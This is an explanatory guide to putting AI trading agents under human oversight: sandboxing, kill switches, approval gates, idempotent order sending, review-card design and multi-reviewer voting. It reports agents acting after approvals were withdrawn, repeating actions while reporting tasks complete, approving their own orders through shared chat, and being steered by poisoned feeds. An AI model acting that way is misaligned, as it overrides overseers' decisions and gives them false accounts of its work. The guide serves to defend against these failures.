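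Some software already supports most of this kind of testing. FinAgent Orchestration's *Live Trading with Robinhood* describes a run that reads the real portfolio, gets orders from the model, checks them against risk rules and sends those that pass to Robinhood for review. The run places the orders only if the deployment allows it. Otherwise, the agent completes every step except the trade.

At 200 proposals a day, the example desk would collect 4,000 in twenty trading days, about 40 of them harmful. A test of that length can still miss rare errors. If the agent picks the wrong company once in every 1,333 orders on average, there is about a 5% chance that it never makes that mistake in the 4,000. At the same rate, it would make the mistake about three times in the next twenty days of live trading.

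The person's trades get real fills, but the agent never has to deal with a rejected or half-filled order of its own.

| Test | Can the model remember the outcome? | Market impact | Real fills | Broker faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical replay | Yes, before its training cutoff | No | No | No |
| Simulated market | No | Only as the designer assumed | No | Only those the designer adds |
| Paper trading | No | No | No | Mostly not |
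| Shadow running | No | Only from the person's trades | Only on the person's trades | Only those the person meets |

Some faults appear only in live running, so the agent should start with a small account and a tight boundary.

### The boundary around the live agent

A separately funded account caps the loss only if it holds cash and cannot borrow. Robinhood warned its employee testers that a margin account, which lets the customer trade with borrowed money, can lose more than the initial investment. The account also should not be refilled automatically from the customer's other money.

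An agent's software identifies itself to the broker with a key, a long secret code. Some brokers and crypto exchanges let the customer choose what each key can do, and the agent's key should not be able to withdraw money. None of the ten commands that Robinhood listed for outside agents in June 2026 was for withdrawals.

A thief with a key that allows trades but not withdrawals can still empty the account by making it buy the thief's nearly worthless stock at an inflated price. Price limits and a list of approved stocks block most such trades.

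The agent should be able to propose an order but never approve one, so only the approval gate should hold the broker key. The agent can safely have the eight of Robinhood's ten commands that only read data or simulate an order. It must also not have access to the reviewers' logins. If reviewers approve orders by typing "yes" in a chat where the agent can post under their names, the agent can approve its own orders.

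Network limits restrict which outside computers the agent can contact. A trading agent needs little beyond its data feeds, the approval gate and the company that hosts its model. Blocking the rest makes it harder for instructions on a malicious web page to reach the agent, or for the agent to leak account data. In 2026, some AI test environments that their operators believed were closed turned out to be connected to the internet. The desk should test its block by trying to reach a forbidden address from inside the sandbox, and should keep live broker keys out of the test system.

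An approved feed can still carry false information. Ren and colleagues describe an experiment in which 69% of fake news items reached the agent's decision and 26.7% changed the trade. Network limits don't protect against this, so the desk still needs order limits and reviewers.

### What a stop switch does to orders already sent

An agent may not stop when told to, because the model may misread the instruction or be in the middle of another task. A stop switch therefore has to work without relying on the agent. It should run on a separate system with its own broker key, and the agent should have no way to turn it off or restart trading. Robinhood warns that AI-driven strategies may be "difficult to monitor or stop in real time".

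The switch can delete an order that is waiting at the approval gate. It can also ask the broker to cancel an open order, but that order may fill before the request arrives. Whatever has already filled stays in the account.

The switch should block new orders before it cancels old ones, or the agent may replace each order as it is cancelled. It then has to check the broker's list of open orders, because the agent's record may be wrong. It should leave in place any stop-loss orders that protect existing holdings. A person can then decide whether to sell the holdings, since selling everything at once may cost more than keeping them for an hour.

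### The worst loss on a $50,000 account

Suppose an agent has a $50,000 cash account, cannot borrow or sell short, and can spend at most $5,000 per order. It also has a daily loss limit of 2%, or $1,000. When the account falls to $49,000, software stops new purchases and sells all the agent's holdings.

The order cap limits the loss from one mistaken order to $5,000, even if the stock becomes worthless. It does not protect the whole account, because the agent can spend all $50,000 in ten such orders, possibly on the same stock.

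The daily limit works well if prices fall gradually. With the account fully invested, it triggers after a 2% fall. If the sales then go through 0.1% lower, they cost another $49, for a total loss of $1,049.

But prices can jump. Suppose the agent has put everything into 1,000 shares that close at $50, and the company announces bad news overnight. The first trade the next morning is at $40. The account is now worth $40,000, and the desk has lost $10,000, ten times its daily limit. The code could not sell at $49 because nobody was buying at that price. A stop-loss order would also have sold at about $40. If the code measures losses from the morning's first price instead of the previous close, it won't count the overnight fall and will let the agent lose another $800.

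| What happens | Loss |
|---|---|
| Prices fall gradually and the daily limit works | $1,049 |
| One $5,000 holding becomes worthless overnight | $5,000 |
| The whole account is in one stock that opens 20% lower | $10,000 |
| The agent loses exactly 2% a day for 20 trading days | About $16,600 |
| Every holding becomes worthless | $50,000 |

The worst possible loss is therefore the full $50,000, however unlikely, and only the amount in the account guarantees that it can't be larger. A $5,000 cap on the total holding in any one stock would reduce the loss from the 20% gap to $1,000. It would help less if the whole market opened lower, since a 7% fall across all ten holdings would still cost $3,500. A limit on the total loss since the account opened would stop an agent that loses a little every day.

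## Sending an order out for approval, step by step

The example desk's agent proposes to buy 60 more shares of a $50 stock in which the desk already holds $48,000. The order has to wait for approval because it would take the holding to $51,000, above the desk's $50,000 threshold. Reviewers may answer on different devices, an hour apart. Meanwhile the price can move, the software can restart, and the agent can propose something else. The approval channel has to ensure that the broker receives only the order the reviewers approved, and receives it just once.

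*AllPath* (Zhang, 2026) describes a working channel of this kind. AllPath is a personal trading agent that has run in a paper-trading account at a broker since August 2026, with Zhang as its only reviewer.

### Proposing the order and freezing its terms

The agent starts by submitting a proposal to the gate, using its only trading command. Similarly, AllPath's chat agent can propose an order but can't place one or approve anything, including its own proposals.

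Code then applies the desk's limits and decides whether the order has to wait.

If the order has to wait, the gate writes out its exact terms: the account, the stock, buy or sell, 60 shares, a limit price of $50.10, and good for today only. It then calculates the text's digest, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character. Each approval applies to one digest, so the agent can't get approval for 60 shares and use it for 600. The UT Austin course lecture *Authorization you build* teaches that an approval should cover "one exact effect", never a goal.

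Coding agents have already had failures of this kind. Santos-Grueiro (*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, 2026) examined 17 security flaws, all since fixed, in three agent products. In 12 of them, the product did something the approval didn't cover, such as running a command with arguments that the approval screen had left out. In the other five, the approval remained valid after something had changed, such as the contents of an approved script. A trading desk's digest therefore has to cover everything the broker will act on. If it leaves out the account, an approval meant for the paper account will also be valid for the live one.

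If the agent changes the order to 80 shares, it has to submit a new request, and the gate should void the old one. Otherwise the reviewers could approve both, and the desk would buy 140 shares. AllPath does this for trading strategies, but not for orders. When its chat agent revises a strategy, the software marks the waiting draft as superseded and disables its approval link.

### Saving the request before telling anyone

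The gate should save the request in a database before it notifies anyone. If it sent the notification first and crashed before saving the request, a reviewer would have a link to a request that no longer existed. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends the same sequence for the material reviewers need, such as the agent's reasoning and its data sources.

If the system crashes after saving a request but before notifying the reviewers, nobody will know the request exists. A background job should look for such requests and send the missing notifications. Some reviewers may then get two messages, but both lead to the same request, so this does no harm.

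Repeating other steps can be harmful, so AllPath marks each incoming chat message as read before processing it. A crash can therefore lose a message, which the operator can retype, but it can't make the agent process the same message twice and propose a second order.

In pseudocode, the steps so far are:

```
propose(order):                        # the agent's only trading command
    group = apply_limits_and_sort(order)
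    if group is "barred":    log it and stop
    if group is not "held":  send it under the desk's other rules and stop

    r.id      = new random ID
    r.terms   = account, stock, side, quantity, type, limit price, validity
    r.facts   = holding, cash, bid and offer at this moment
    r.digest  = digest(r.terms)
    r.expires = now + time limit
    r.status  = "waiting"

    in one database transaction:
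        void any older request that r replaces
        save r
    notify the reviewers
```

### Pausing and resuming the agent

A program that keeps running while it waits for an answer will lose its place if the computer restarts. Several development tools solve this by saving the agent's state and reloading it later.

LangGraph, LangChain's framework for building agents, pauses when the code calls `interrupt`. According to LangChain's documentation, the framework saves the agent's state and waits indefinitely. When it resumes, it runs the current step again from the beginning, not from the line where it stopped. If that step placed an order before the pause, it will place another one afterward. LangChain recommends putting such actions after the pause or in a separate step, and reading the price again after a long wait.

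In OpenAI's Agents SDK, a developer marks a tool as needing approval, and the run stops before the tool executes. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* explains that the program can then turn the paused run into text, store it in a database and shut down. The SDK also has an option to approve the tool for the rest of the run, and that decision survives saving and reloading. A trading desk should never use this option on the tool that places orders, because a single approval would cover every later order in the run, whatever its size.

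If the software is updated while a request is waiting, the new code may also be unable to read the run that the old code saved. OpenAI suggests keeping both versions installed and storing a version number with each run. It is easier for a trading desk to void its waiting requests before an update and let the agent propose the orders again.

Cloudflare, which runs software for other companies on its network, offers a function called `waitForApproval` that can wait months for a decision. The basic sample in Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* processes an expense after the wait without checking whether the request was approved or timed out, although a separate sample on timeouts does check. A trading desk that copied only the basic sample could place an order even though no reviewer had answered the request.

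These tools record where the agent paused, but they don't check whether an order is still safe to send. Santos-Grueiro found that LangChain's approval software matches approvals to waiting actions by their position in a list, and doesn't reread outside facts before acting. OpenAI's SDK matches the action's ID and arguments, which is safer but also can't detect a change in the market. The gate should therefore keep its own record of the decision and send the order itself. LangChain similarly advises that, when a separate system handles approvals, the agent should treat the signal to resume only as notice that the person has come back, and then look up the decision.

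### Asking for approval on another device

Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) is an open standard for getting a person's consent on a different device from the one where the request began. Fernandez, Walter and colleagues (2021), in *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow*, give the example of a shopper who uses a phone to authorize a payment at a store's terminal. At a trading desk it could work like this:

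1. The gate sends a login service the reviewer's identifier and a short message, such as "BUY 60 XYZ 7F3K".
2. The service immediately returns a random request ID and the number of seconds until it expires.
3. The service contacts the reviewer's phone, confirms who they are and asks them to approve or deny.
4. The gate gets the result by asking the service every few seconds, by waiting for a notification that the result is ready, or by having the service send it directly.
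5. If the reviewer approved, the service issues a token, a digital proof of the approval. When the gate has to collect the token, the request ID stops working as soon as it does so.

A denial and an expired request produce different errors, so the gate can tell a reviewer who said no from one who never answered.

The message in a CIBA request should be short and use plain characters, so it may not have room for all the terms of an order. The gate has to store the request ID with the order's digest and show the full terms elsewhere. Each request also names exactly one person, so a desk that asks three reviewers must send three requests and count the answers itself.

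The OpenID Foundation's *Financial-grade API* adapts CIBA for financial services. Auth0's *Secure “Human in the Loop” Interactions for AI Agents*, a blog post from a company that sells login software, applies it to agents and uses a stock purchase as its example.

### Chat, email, phone app or dashboard

Auth0 mentions push notifications, email and text messages as ways to reach the person, but doesn't compare their speed. The speeds in this table are estimates based on how people normally use each channel.

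| Channel | Proof of identity | Likely speed | What the reviewer can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | The chat account, which is no proof if the agent can post under the reviewer's name | Fast, unless other messages bury the request | A short summary, usually with the price at the time of sending |
| Email | Weak, since anyone with the mailbox or a forwarded link can answer | Usually the slowest | Longer text, but with old prices |
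| Phone app | Strong if each approval needs a fingerprint or PIN | Fast almost anywhere | Current prices, on a small screen |
| Dashboard | Strong with a password and a second proof, such as a security key | Fast at a desk, slow elsewhere | Current prices, the whole account and past requests |

A good setup alerts reviewers by chat or push notification and has them decide in the phone app or dashboard. The message can then be short, and the reviewer sees current figures after logging in. AWS recommends a similar setup, in which reviewers use an approval app and only that app holds the credentials that let the paused workflow continue.

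Email security software and chat previews often open links in messages automatically. If opening the link counts as approval, one of these tools could approve the order before anyone has read it. The link should open a page where the reviewer has to press a button to approve the order.

AllPath sends approval links to its operator through the messaging app Telegram. Each link works for one request, expires after 24 hours and stops working after its first use, even if the approved action then fails. The database stores only a scrambled form of each link's secret code, so someone who stole the database could not practically recover a working link. But someone who intercepts an unused link could approve that one order. Zhang accepts this risk for a system with one operator. On a desk with several reviewers, a link alone wouldn't show who had approved the order, so it should lead to a login page.

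### Counting each person's vote once

The gate should take the voter's name from their login and ignore any name in the message. Cloudflare's sample code for several approvers rejects a second vote under the same name, but it accepts whatever name the calling program supplies. Unless the desk adds a login check, one person could vote twice under different names, and so could an agent with access to the voting function.

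The votes must also be for the same digest. Suppose an order needs two approvals. Ana approves 60 shares, the agent changes the order to 80, and Ben approves that version. A program that only counts approvals would find two and send the 80-share order, which Ana never saw. Santos-Grueiro describes the general form of this mistake, in which software combines valid parts of different approvals into an approval that nobody gave.

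Two reviewers may also press the button in the same second. If two copies of the program both find enough votes and both send the order, the desk buys 120 shares instead of 60. A review of AllPath's code found a similar fault before it reached the live system. The solution was to make each copy claim the order in the database before sending it, in a single operation that only one copy can complete.

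### Checking the order and the market again

Before sending the order, the gate compares the order's terms with the digest and reruns the pre-trade limit checks. It also has to check whether the facts behind the approval are still true.

Rejecting the order after any change would be too strict, because quotes can change many times a second. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, distinguish between checking whether anything has changed and checking the facts that make an action acceptable. In their example, an agent plans to release a dataset. A routine audit note and a failed quality test both change the record, but only the failed test makes the release unsafe.

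For the 60-share purchase, the relevant facts include the price, the holding, the available cash and whether the market is open. The $50.10 limit prevents the desk from overpaying, but it doesn't protect against bad news. If the stock drops to $46 while the request is waiting, the order will fill as soon as it is approved and sent, even though the reviewers might no longer want the shares. The gate could void any request after the price moves more than, say, 1% in either direction.

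The holding can also change. If the agent submits two requests for 60 shares each, both may show that the holding will reach $51,000, but it will reach $54,000 if the reviewers approve both. Once the first order has gone out, the gate should void the second request and have the agent resubmit it with the correct total.

A broker may accept an order while the market is closed and execute it later. According to Alpaca's *Placing Orders*, if an ordinary order arrives after 4:00 p.m. New York time, the broker holds it until the next trading day. A purchase approved at 4:05 could therefore go through the next morning, despite overnight news that the reviewers hadn't seen when they approved it.

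AllPath applies a revision to a trading strategy only if the live strategy file is identical, byte for byte, to the version the agent used for its proposal. The approval screen also compares the proposal with the current file each time the operator opens it, and warns if the file has changed. Requiring an exact match works for files that seldom change but not for prices, so for orders AllPath shows the current price and lets the person decide. In one case, a sale meant to happen above $1,050 a share went through at $1,038 because of the wait for approval.

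The agent can't be relied on to notice such changes. Santos-Grueiro gave five models tasks on simulated business services and, partway through, withdrew the approval or changed a fact it depended on. When nobody told the models, four went ahead in 25 to 34 of the 36 runs each was given. The fifth did so in 17 of the 22 runs that its provider didn't block. A prompt notice almost eliminated the problem for three of the models, but a check at the gate works even if no notice arrives.

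If a check fails, the gate should void the request rather than adjust the order, since nobody has approved the adjusted version.

### Sending the order once

Suppose the gate sends the order and the connection drops before the broker replies. If the gate resends the order, the desk may buy 120 shares, and if it doesn't, the desk may buy none.

The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a unique code that the sender attaches to a request. The receiver carries out the request only once and returns the original result for any repeat with the same key.

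Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine models in 25,930 simulated runs of office tasks such as billing customers and sending email. When an action had succeeded but the reply was lost, the six strongest models repeated it in just 0.5% of runs, because they checked before trying again. When the original request was still on its way, the check found nothing, and they repeated the action in 56% of runs. In a comparison of four of the models, allowing a key on every action reduced duplicates from 28% to 4%. The rest occurred because the agent left the key off its first attempt or changed it on the second. The gate should therefore attach the key itself, using the request's ID.

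Not every broker supports keys for orders. Alpaca (2026) states in its documentation that repeating a key with the same request returns the original result, while reusing it with a different request returns an error. A desk should confirm that this covers order placement before relying on it. Alpaca does let customers assign their own ID to each order and use it to look up the order later.

The American broker tastytrade offers no such key for orders, and its *Idempotency & retries* warns that two submissions with the same customer ID can create two orders. After a timeout, it tells customers to search for the order and submit it again only if it isn't there. This kind of check failed in Li's runs when the original request was still in transit. Li also proved that no method based on checking alone can guarantee exactly one execution unless the time a request can spend in transit has a known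 limit.

The gate should instead mark a buy order as uncertain and ask a person to investigate, because missing a purchase usually costs less than making it twice. If the order is a sale that reduces risk, the person should investigate immediately.

Customers who connect an agent to tastytrade through MCP get more protection. Each order needs a single-use code from a simulation of that exact order, so a repeated message fails. The agent can presumably get a new code by simulating the order again, so this doesn't stop it from placing a second, identical order.

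The rest of the channel looks like this:

```
vote(login, request_id, digest_shown, answer):
    person = the user who is logged in     # never a name in the message
    in one database transaction:
        r = load and lock the request
        require r.status is "waiting" and r has not expired
        require person is a reviewer who has not voted on r
        require digest_shown equals r.digest
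        save the vote
        r.status = approval_rule(r.votes)  # waiting, approved or rejected
    if r.status is "approved":  release(r)

release(r):
    change r.status from "approved" to "sending"
        # stop if another process has already done so
    if r has expired, or its terms, limits or facts fail the new check:
        r.status = "void"; stop
    reply = broker.place(r.terms, client ID = r.id)
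    if reply contains no broker order ID and no clear rejection:
        r.status = "uncertain"; alert a person; stop
    record the reply
```

After a crash, a background job can release requests that are still marked "approved". It should treat any marked "sending" as uncertain, because the order may already have gone out.

### Keeping a record

AWS recommends logging who reviewed each request, what they decided, and when the system notified them and received their answer. A trading desk also needs to log the order's digest, the market facts when the order was proposed and at the final check, the broker's order ID, and every fill.

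The submission time and the fill time belong in separate fields. AllPath once showed an order as filled on Monday afternoon, when it was submitted, although it filled on Tuesday morning. Another time, the broker's reply reported success but contained no order ID, and AllPath recorded trades that never happened. Zhang found that error by reading the log.

The desk should compare its records with the broker's list of orders at least once a day, because the agent's own account of what it did is not enough. In 90% of Li's runs with a duplicated action, the agent reported completing the task.

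Cloudflare describes the approval log in its sample code as immutable, but the log is an ordinary table in the agent's own database that other code in the agent could edit. A desk should store the log where the agent can't write to it, and let the approval gate add entries but not change or delete them.

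## What the reviewer needs to see

Even if the gate delivers an order intact to the right person, that person may approve a mistake because the screen makes it hard to spot. Citigroup lost $48 million this way in May 2022. In that case a human trader was checking their own order, but someone reviewing an agent's orders can face the same problem.

### Citigroup's mistaken sale

On the morning of May 2, a trader in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares as a basket, a single order covering many stocks. The order form had one box for the value in dollars and another for the number of units of a stock index. The trader typed 58 million into the units box. At about $7,684 per unit, the basket came to $444 billion across 349 stocks, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a UK financial regulator.

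The trader checked the value before continuing, but looked at a field that multiplied the number of units by the index price. Because a data feed was down, the software used a price of −1, so the field showed −58,000,000, which looked like a $58 million sale. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total, but the trader didn't check them.

A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority counts 65 hard blocks among them, which the trader could not override. The rest were soft warnings, and the trader overrode them all with one click. The only one of these about the basket's total size was at the bottom of the list, and it showed a message about missing market data instead of a figure.

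The hard blocks removed $248 billion of the basket. A final box showed that the remaining 291 orders were worth about $196 billion, more than 3,000 times the intended sale, and the trader clicked OK. Later controls suspended most of these orders, but Citigroup still sold $1.4 billion of shares in the 14 minutes before the trader canceled the rest. The FCA fined the firm £27.8 million and the PRA £33.9 million.

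| What the trader needed to know | What the screens showed |
|---|---|
| The total value of the basket | −58,000,000 in the field the trader checked, and no figure in the warning |
| Whether the total matched the plan | About $196 billion in the final box, with no other figure to compare it to |
| Which warnings were serious | The first 18 of 711 lines, with hard and soft warnings in one list |
| The desk's position after the sale | Nothing until the trader opened a separate risk system |

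The trader noticed the error when they opened that risk system to check a junior colleague's work. They expected the desk to have a long position of about $1.1 billion, which would gain if prices rose, but saw a short position of $800 million that was growing quickly. Two monitoring teams had received alerts, but neither warned the trader.

A clearer screen might not have been enough, since the final box did show the right total. Traders on the desk were used to closing such pop-ups. In November 2020, one of them had closed a similar pop-up that contained a genuine warning, and explained that the pop-up often appeared because of data problems. The regulators gave more importance to the lack of a pre-trade limit. Citigroup's New York desk had a hard limit on the total value of a basket from 2013, but the London desk had none until 11 days after the mistake.

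### Four approval screens compared

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, November 2026) tested how much the approval screen matters. Eighty volunteers approved or denied requests from an AI agent that handled email, documents and purchasing. Each volunteer used one of four screens and made 12 decisions. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions.

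In one example, the user tells the agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. The agent copies the raw invoice data into a file, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so the request seems fine to anyone who doesn't know how the agent made the file.

The plain prompt described the next action in a few words, and the second screen added the action's exact details. The third added the user's original instruction and a full log of the agent's earlier steps. The fourth had the same facts as the third, but combined the relevant ones in a statement just above the buttons. In the invoice example, the statement was that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and would now send it to the auditor.

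| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Sound requests rejected | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Full log | 32.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Consequences assembled | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The further drop in unsafe approvals, from 32.5% with the log to 24.2% with the assembled screen, is uncertain because it amounts to only ten decisions (39 of 120 against 29 of 120). With 20 people per screen, two unusually careless people in one group could account for most of it. After adjusting for differences between people and tasks, Hossain and colleagues estimated a reduction of 7.9 percentage points. Their 95% interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so the assembled screen may be no better than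 the log.

The fuller screens also had drawbacks. People using the screen with assembled consequences took about twice as long per decision as those using the plain prompt. They also rejected more of the sound requests and rated the work as considerably more demanding.

At the example desk, where 20 orders a day wait for approval, the extra time would be less than six minutes a day. If all 200 orders waited, it would be 56 minutes. If the study's error rates also held at this desk, then every five or six trading days the reviewer using the fuller screen would stop one more harmful order and wrongly reject about six more sound ones. This is probably worthwhile when the sound orders are small purchases that the agent can propose again.

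The desk's rates could be quite different. Half of the study's requests were unsafe, compared with about 3% of the orders held at the desk, and people who rarely see a bad request may look less carefully. The assembled statement also didn't help people catch violations that depended on a chain of several steps. They approved 7 of 30 such requests whether they saw the log or the assembled screen.

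### Checks that could not find the fault

A reviewer who has the facts can still miss a problem by checking the wrong ones. In *Looks Fine to Me* (October 2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues reported on 36 people who each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, which broke a written requirement but passed the checks supplied with the task. The instructions had warned participants that these checks covered only basic functions.

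Participants fixed the defect in 28 of the 71 cases with a recorded outcome and missed it or left it unfixed in the other 43. Few of them had accepted the code without looking, as the table shows.

| How the review ended | Cases |
|---|---|
| The participant ran only the required checks | 6 |
| The participant made general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| The participant tested for a plausible but different fault | 5 |
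| The participant's test exposed the defect, but they misread the result | 5 |
| The participant recognized the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| The participant fixed the defect | 28 |

One task was to add up a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a canceled charge would not necessarily reveal this error. Testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero and the code would return the full charge.

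In 34 of the 43 unsuccessful cases, participants rated their confidence in the final code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect. Participants were probably reassured by passing a check that could not have exposed the fault. One participant told Dissanayake and colleagues that when the tests passed, "I assumed the solution was correct."

The time participants spent on a task was a better guide than their confidence to whether they had dealt with the defect. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes when they had and 5.8 when they hadn't, though some of the difference must be the time needed to fix the defect. Skill also seemed to matter. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, but there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

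A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that directly followed a task with an obvious failure. When a correct task came in between, they fixed only 1 of 11. Those 11 cases came from six people, so the true difference could easily be smaller.

Neither study involved trading. The volunteers in the approval-screen study reviewed office tasks, and the programmers could test the code by running it, but a reviewer can't try out a trade before approving it. The exact rates are therefore a poor guide for a trading desk, though similar mistakes seem likely. A line such as "all limits passed" could reassure a reviewer much as the passing checks reassured the programmers, even though an order for the wrong company can pass every limit.

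### An approval card for one order

Take the example desk's order for 60 shares of XYZ, and suppose the desk has told the agent to buy 60 shares after any day on which the stock falls 2% or more. A plain approval card might look like this:

```
BUY 60 XYZ, about $3,000
XYZ fell more than 2% yesterday, so the buying rule applies.
All limits passed.

[Approve]   [Reject]
```

A reviewer would probably approve it. The sum is small, the reason matches the desk's rule, and nothing on the card suggests a problem. But XYZ actually fell 1.2%, so the rule doesn't apply. A better card would let the reviewer see this without looking anything up:

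| Line on the card | What the reviewer sees | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Exact terms | Buy 60 shares of XYZ in the live account at $50.10 or less, today only; cost at most $3,006 | The order saved at the gate |
| Position | 960 shares now, 1,020 after the trade, worth $50,592 or 5.1% of the account | Broker |
| Desk's instruction | "Buy 60 shares after any day on which XYZ falls 2% or more" | The desk's saved rules |
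| Agent's reason | "XYZ fell more than 2% yesterday" | Agent, unchecked |
| Evidence against | XYZ fell 1.2% yesterday, from $50.61 to $50.00. The company reports its results after today's close. | Broker's prices; company calendar |
| Price | $50.00 at the proposal (10:05), $49.60 now (10:47), down 0.8% | Broker |
| Limits | 3% of the $100,000 cap on one order; $592 over the $50,000 holding that needs approval | The gate's calculation |
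| Recent purchases | The agent has bought 60 shares four times in the past month | Broker |

The card puts the agent's reason directly above the evidence against it, so the reviewer can compare them without searching. At Citigroup, the warning about the total was hundreds of lines below the last line the trader could see. A phone may show only the first five or six lines of a card, so the terms, the resulting position and any conflict should come first.

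The lines on position and recent purchases show that the agent has built up its holding in small orders. These 60 shares would bring the total bought in a month to 300, worth about $15,000, and none of the four earlier purchases needed approval. This resembles the invoice example, in which each step looked acceptable on its own.

The desk's instruction is on the card because people readily approve actions they never asked for. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without professional software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. One group had written rules in advance for which actions the agent could take freely, which it had to ask about and which it could never take. Across that group, 148 actions beyond the task went ahead, and participants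 had approved 133 of them when asked. This doesn't prove that repeating the instruction would have helped, but the instruction takes up only one line of the card.

The evidence against an order should come from a fixed list of checks that code runs every time. If the agent chose the evidence, it could leave out a fact that its reasoning had missed. The list should depend on why the order is waiting for approval. For a stock the desk has never owned, the card should show the full company name, its line of business and companies with similar names. For an unusually large order, it should show the agent's typical order size in that stock. Each check targets a particular mistake, as the test with an equal refund did in the coding study.

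Code can also compare the agent's reason with the facts when the rule is this simple. If the rule requires a 2% fall and the price fell 1.2%, the gate can reject the order without sending it to a reviewer. Reviewers are more useful for reasons that code can't check, such as a claim that a company's new product will sell well.

The card should mark missing facts as missing and disable the approve button until the gate has the current price and position. Citigroup's system replaced a missing price with −1 and let the trader override the warning about missing data. But blocking on missing facts can also stop legitimate work. When Hossain and colleagues tested a version of their software that blocked any action it could not fully trace, incomplete records reduced the share of legitimate tasks the agent finished from 83% to 77%.

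### Why the facts must come from the broker

An agent that has misunderstood an order will probably describe it incorrectly too. Suppose it means to buy shares in one company but enters the stock symbol of another with a similar name. If the agent writes the card, the card may name the intended company, and the reviewer will approve a purchase that looks right. If the gate looks up the company name from the symbol in the order, the reviewer sees which company's shares the broker will buy.

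The order previews that Robinhood announced in May come from the agent. Robinhood warns on its help page that it does not guarantee the accuracy or completeness of anything an agent produces. The gate can instead get positions and real-time prices directly from the broker.

Some brokers calculate the effect of an order without placing it. According to Interactive Brokers' *Preview Order / WhatIf Order*, the broker returns the cost, the commission and any warnings, along with account figures before and after the trade. In its example, ten shares cost $1,977.60 plus $1 commission. The page describes the three position figures as the cost of the order. This looks like a mistake, because Interactive Brokers' *New Order Preview* describes them as the projected change in the holding. A desk should check such figures against a holding it knows before showing them to reviewers.

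The dry run in tastytrade's *Margin Requirements Dry Run* compares the account's buying power before and after an order. It doesn't create the order, so the gate can safely repeat it each time a reviewer opens the card.

Broker data can also be wrong or late, as the failed feed at Citigroup shows, so each figure needs a timestamp. Facts from elsewhere, especially news, need a named source because a false story that misled the agent could also mislead the reviewer. The card should still include the agent's reason for the order, since it can reveal a misunderstanding, but should label it as the agent's claim.

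Software that keeps its own record of the agent's actions can still miss violations. Hossain and colleagues' monitor never used the agent's account of what it had done. In a separate test on 120 violations, it flagged 107, missed seven and reported that it lacked the evidence to judge the other six. A reviewer who trusted its summaries completely would have approved the seven it missed. The card should therefore link each claim to the record behind it.

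The page that displays the card also needs protection. In February 2025, signers at the crypto exchange Bybit approved a transaction different from the one on their screens, and thieves took $1.46 billion, according to Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*. A trading desk should run the approval page on a system that the agent can't change. For the largest orders, reviewers can also check the holding and the price in the broker's own app, which doesn't depend on the desk's software.

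## How many reviewers, and how many must agree

Each reviewer at the example desk catches 60% of harmful orders, so when one person decides alone, 40% of the harmful orders at the gate go out. The desk has three reviewers and could ask all of them about every held order. Whether this helps depends on the approval rule, which sets how many reviewers must approve an order before it goes out. Under a 2 of 3 rule, all three review the order and two approvals release it.

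### Counting the ways an order can pass

Suppose for now that the reviewers judge independently, so that one person's mistake doesn't make anyone else's more likely. The chance that Ana and Ben approve a harmful order while Carla rejects it is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6, or 9.6%. The other two pairs have the same chance, so exactly two reviewers approve it 28.8% of the time. All three approve it 6.4% of the time (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). A harmful order therefore passes the 2 of 3 rule 35.2% of the time.

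The general formula is:

```
chance of passing = sum, for j from k to n, of  C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j)
```

n is the number of reviewers, k is the number who must approve, and p is the chance that each reviewer approves an order, which is 0.4 for a harmful order and 0.95 for a sound one. C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j reviewers from n.

| Approval rule | Harmful orders that pass | Sound orders that pass |
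|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 40% | 95% |
| 1 of 3 | 78.4% | 99.99% |
| 2 of 3 | 35.2% | 99.3% |
| 2 of 2 | 16% | 90.3% |
| 3 of 3 | 6.4% | 85.7% |

When each reviewer can approve an order alone, adding reviewers makes approval a weaker safeguard. Three such reviewers let through almost twice as many harmful orders as one, and five would let through 92% of harmful orders. A desk could easily adopt this rule without meaning to, by adding reviewers so that somebody is always available.

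The 78.4% figure applies only if an order stays open after someone rejects it. If the first answer is final, only one person decides and the figure is 40% again. The gate also has to detect when the agent resubmits a rejected order, because three tries with three different reviewers give the order the same 78.4% chance of approval.

The 2 of 3 rule makes fewer errors of both kinds than a single reviewer, but only because each reviewer catches more than half of the harmful orders. If fatigue cut that share to 40%, a single reviewer would let 60% of harmful orders pass, and the 2 of 3 rule would let 64.8% pass.

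The economists Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, compared strict and loose approval rules for whole economies. In what they called a polyarchy, a firm can take up a project that another firm has turned down, which is in effect a 1 of n rule. In a hierarchy, every level has to approve. If people sometimes make mistakes, a polyarchy accepts more good projects than a hierarchy does, and also more bad ones.

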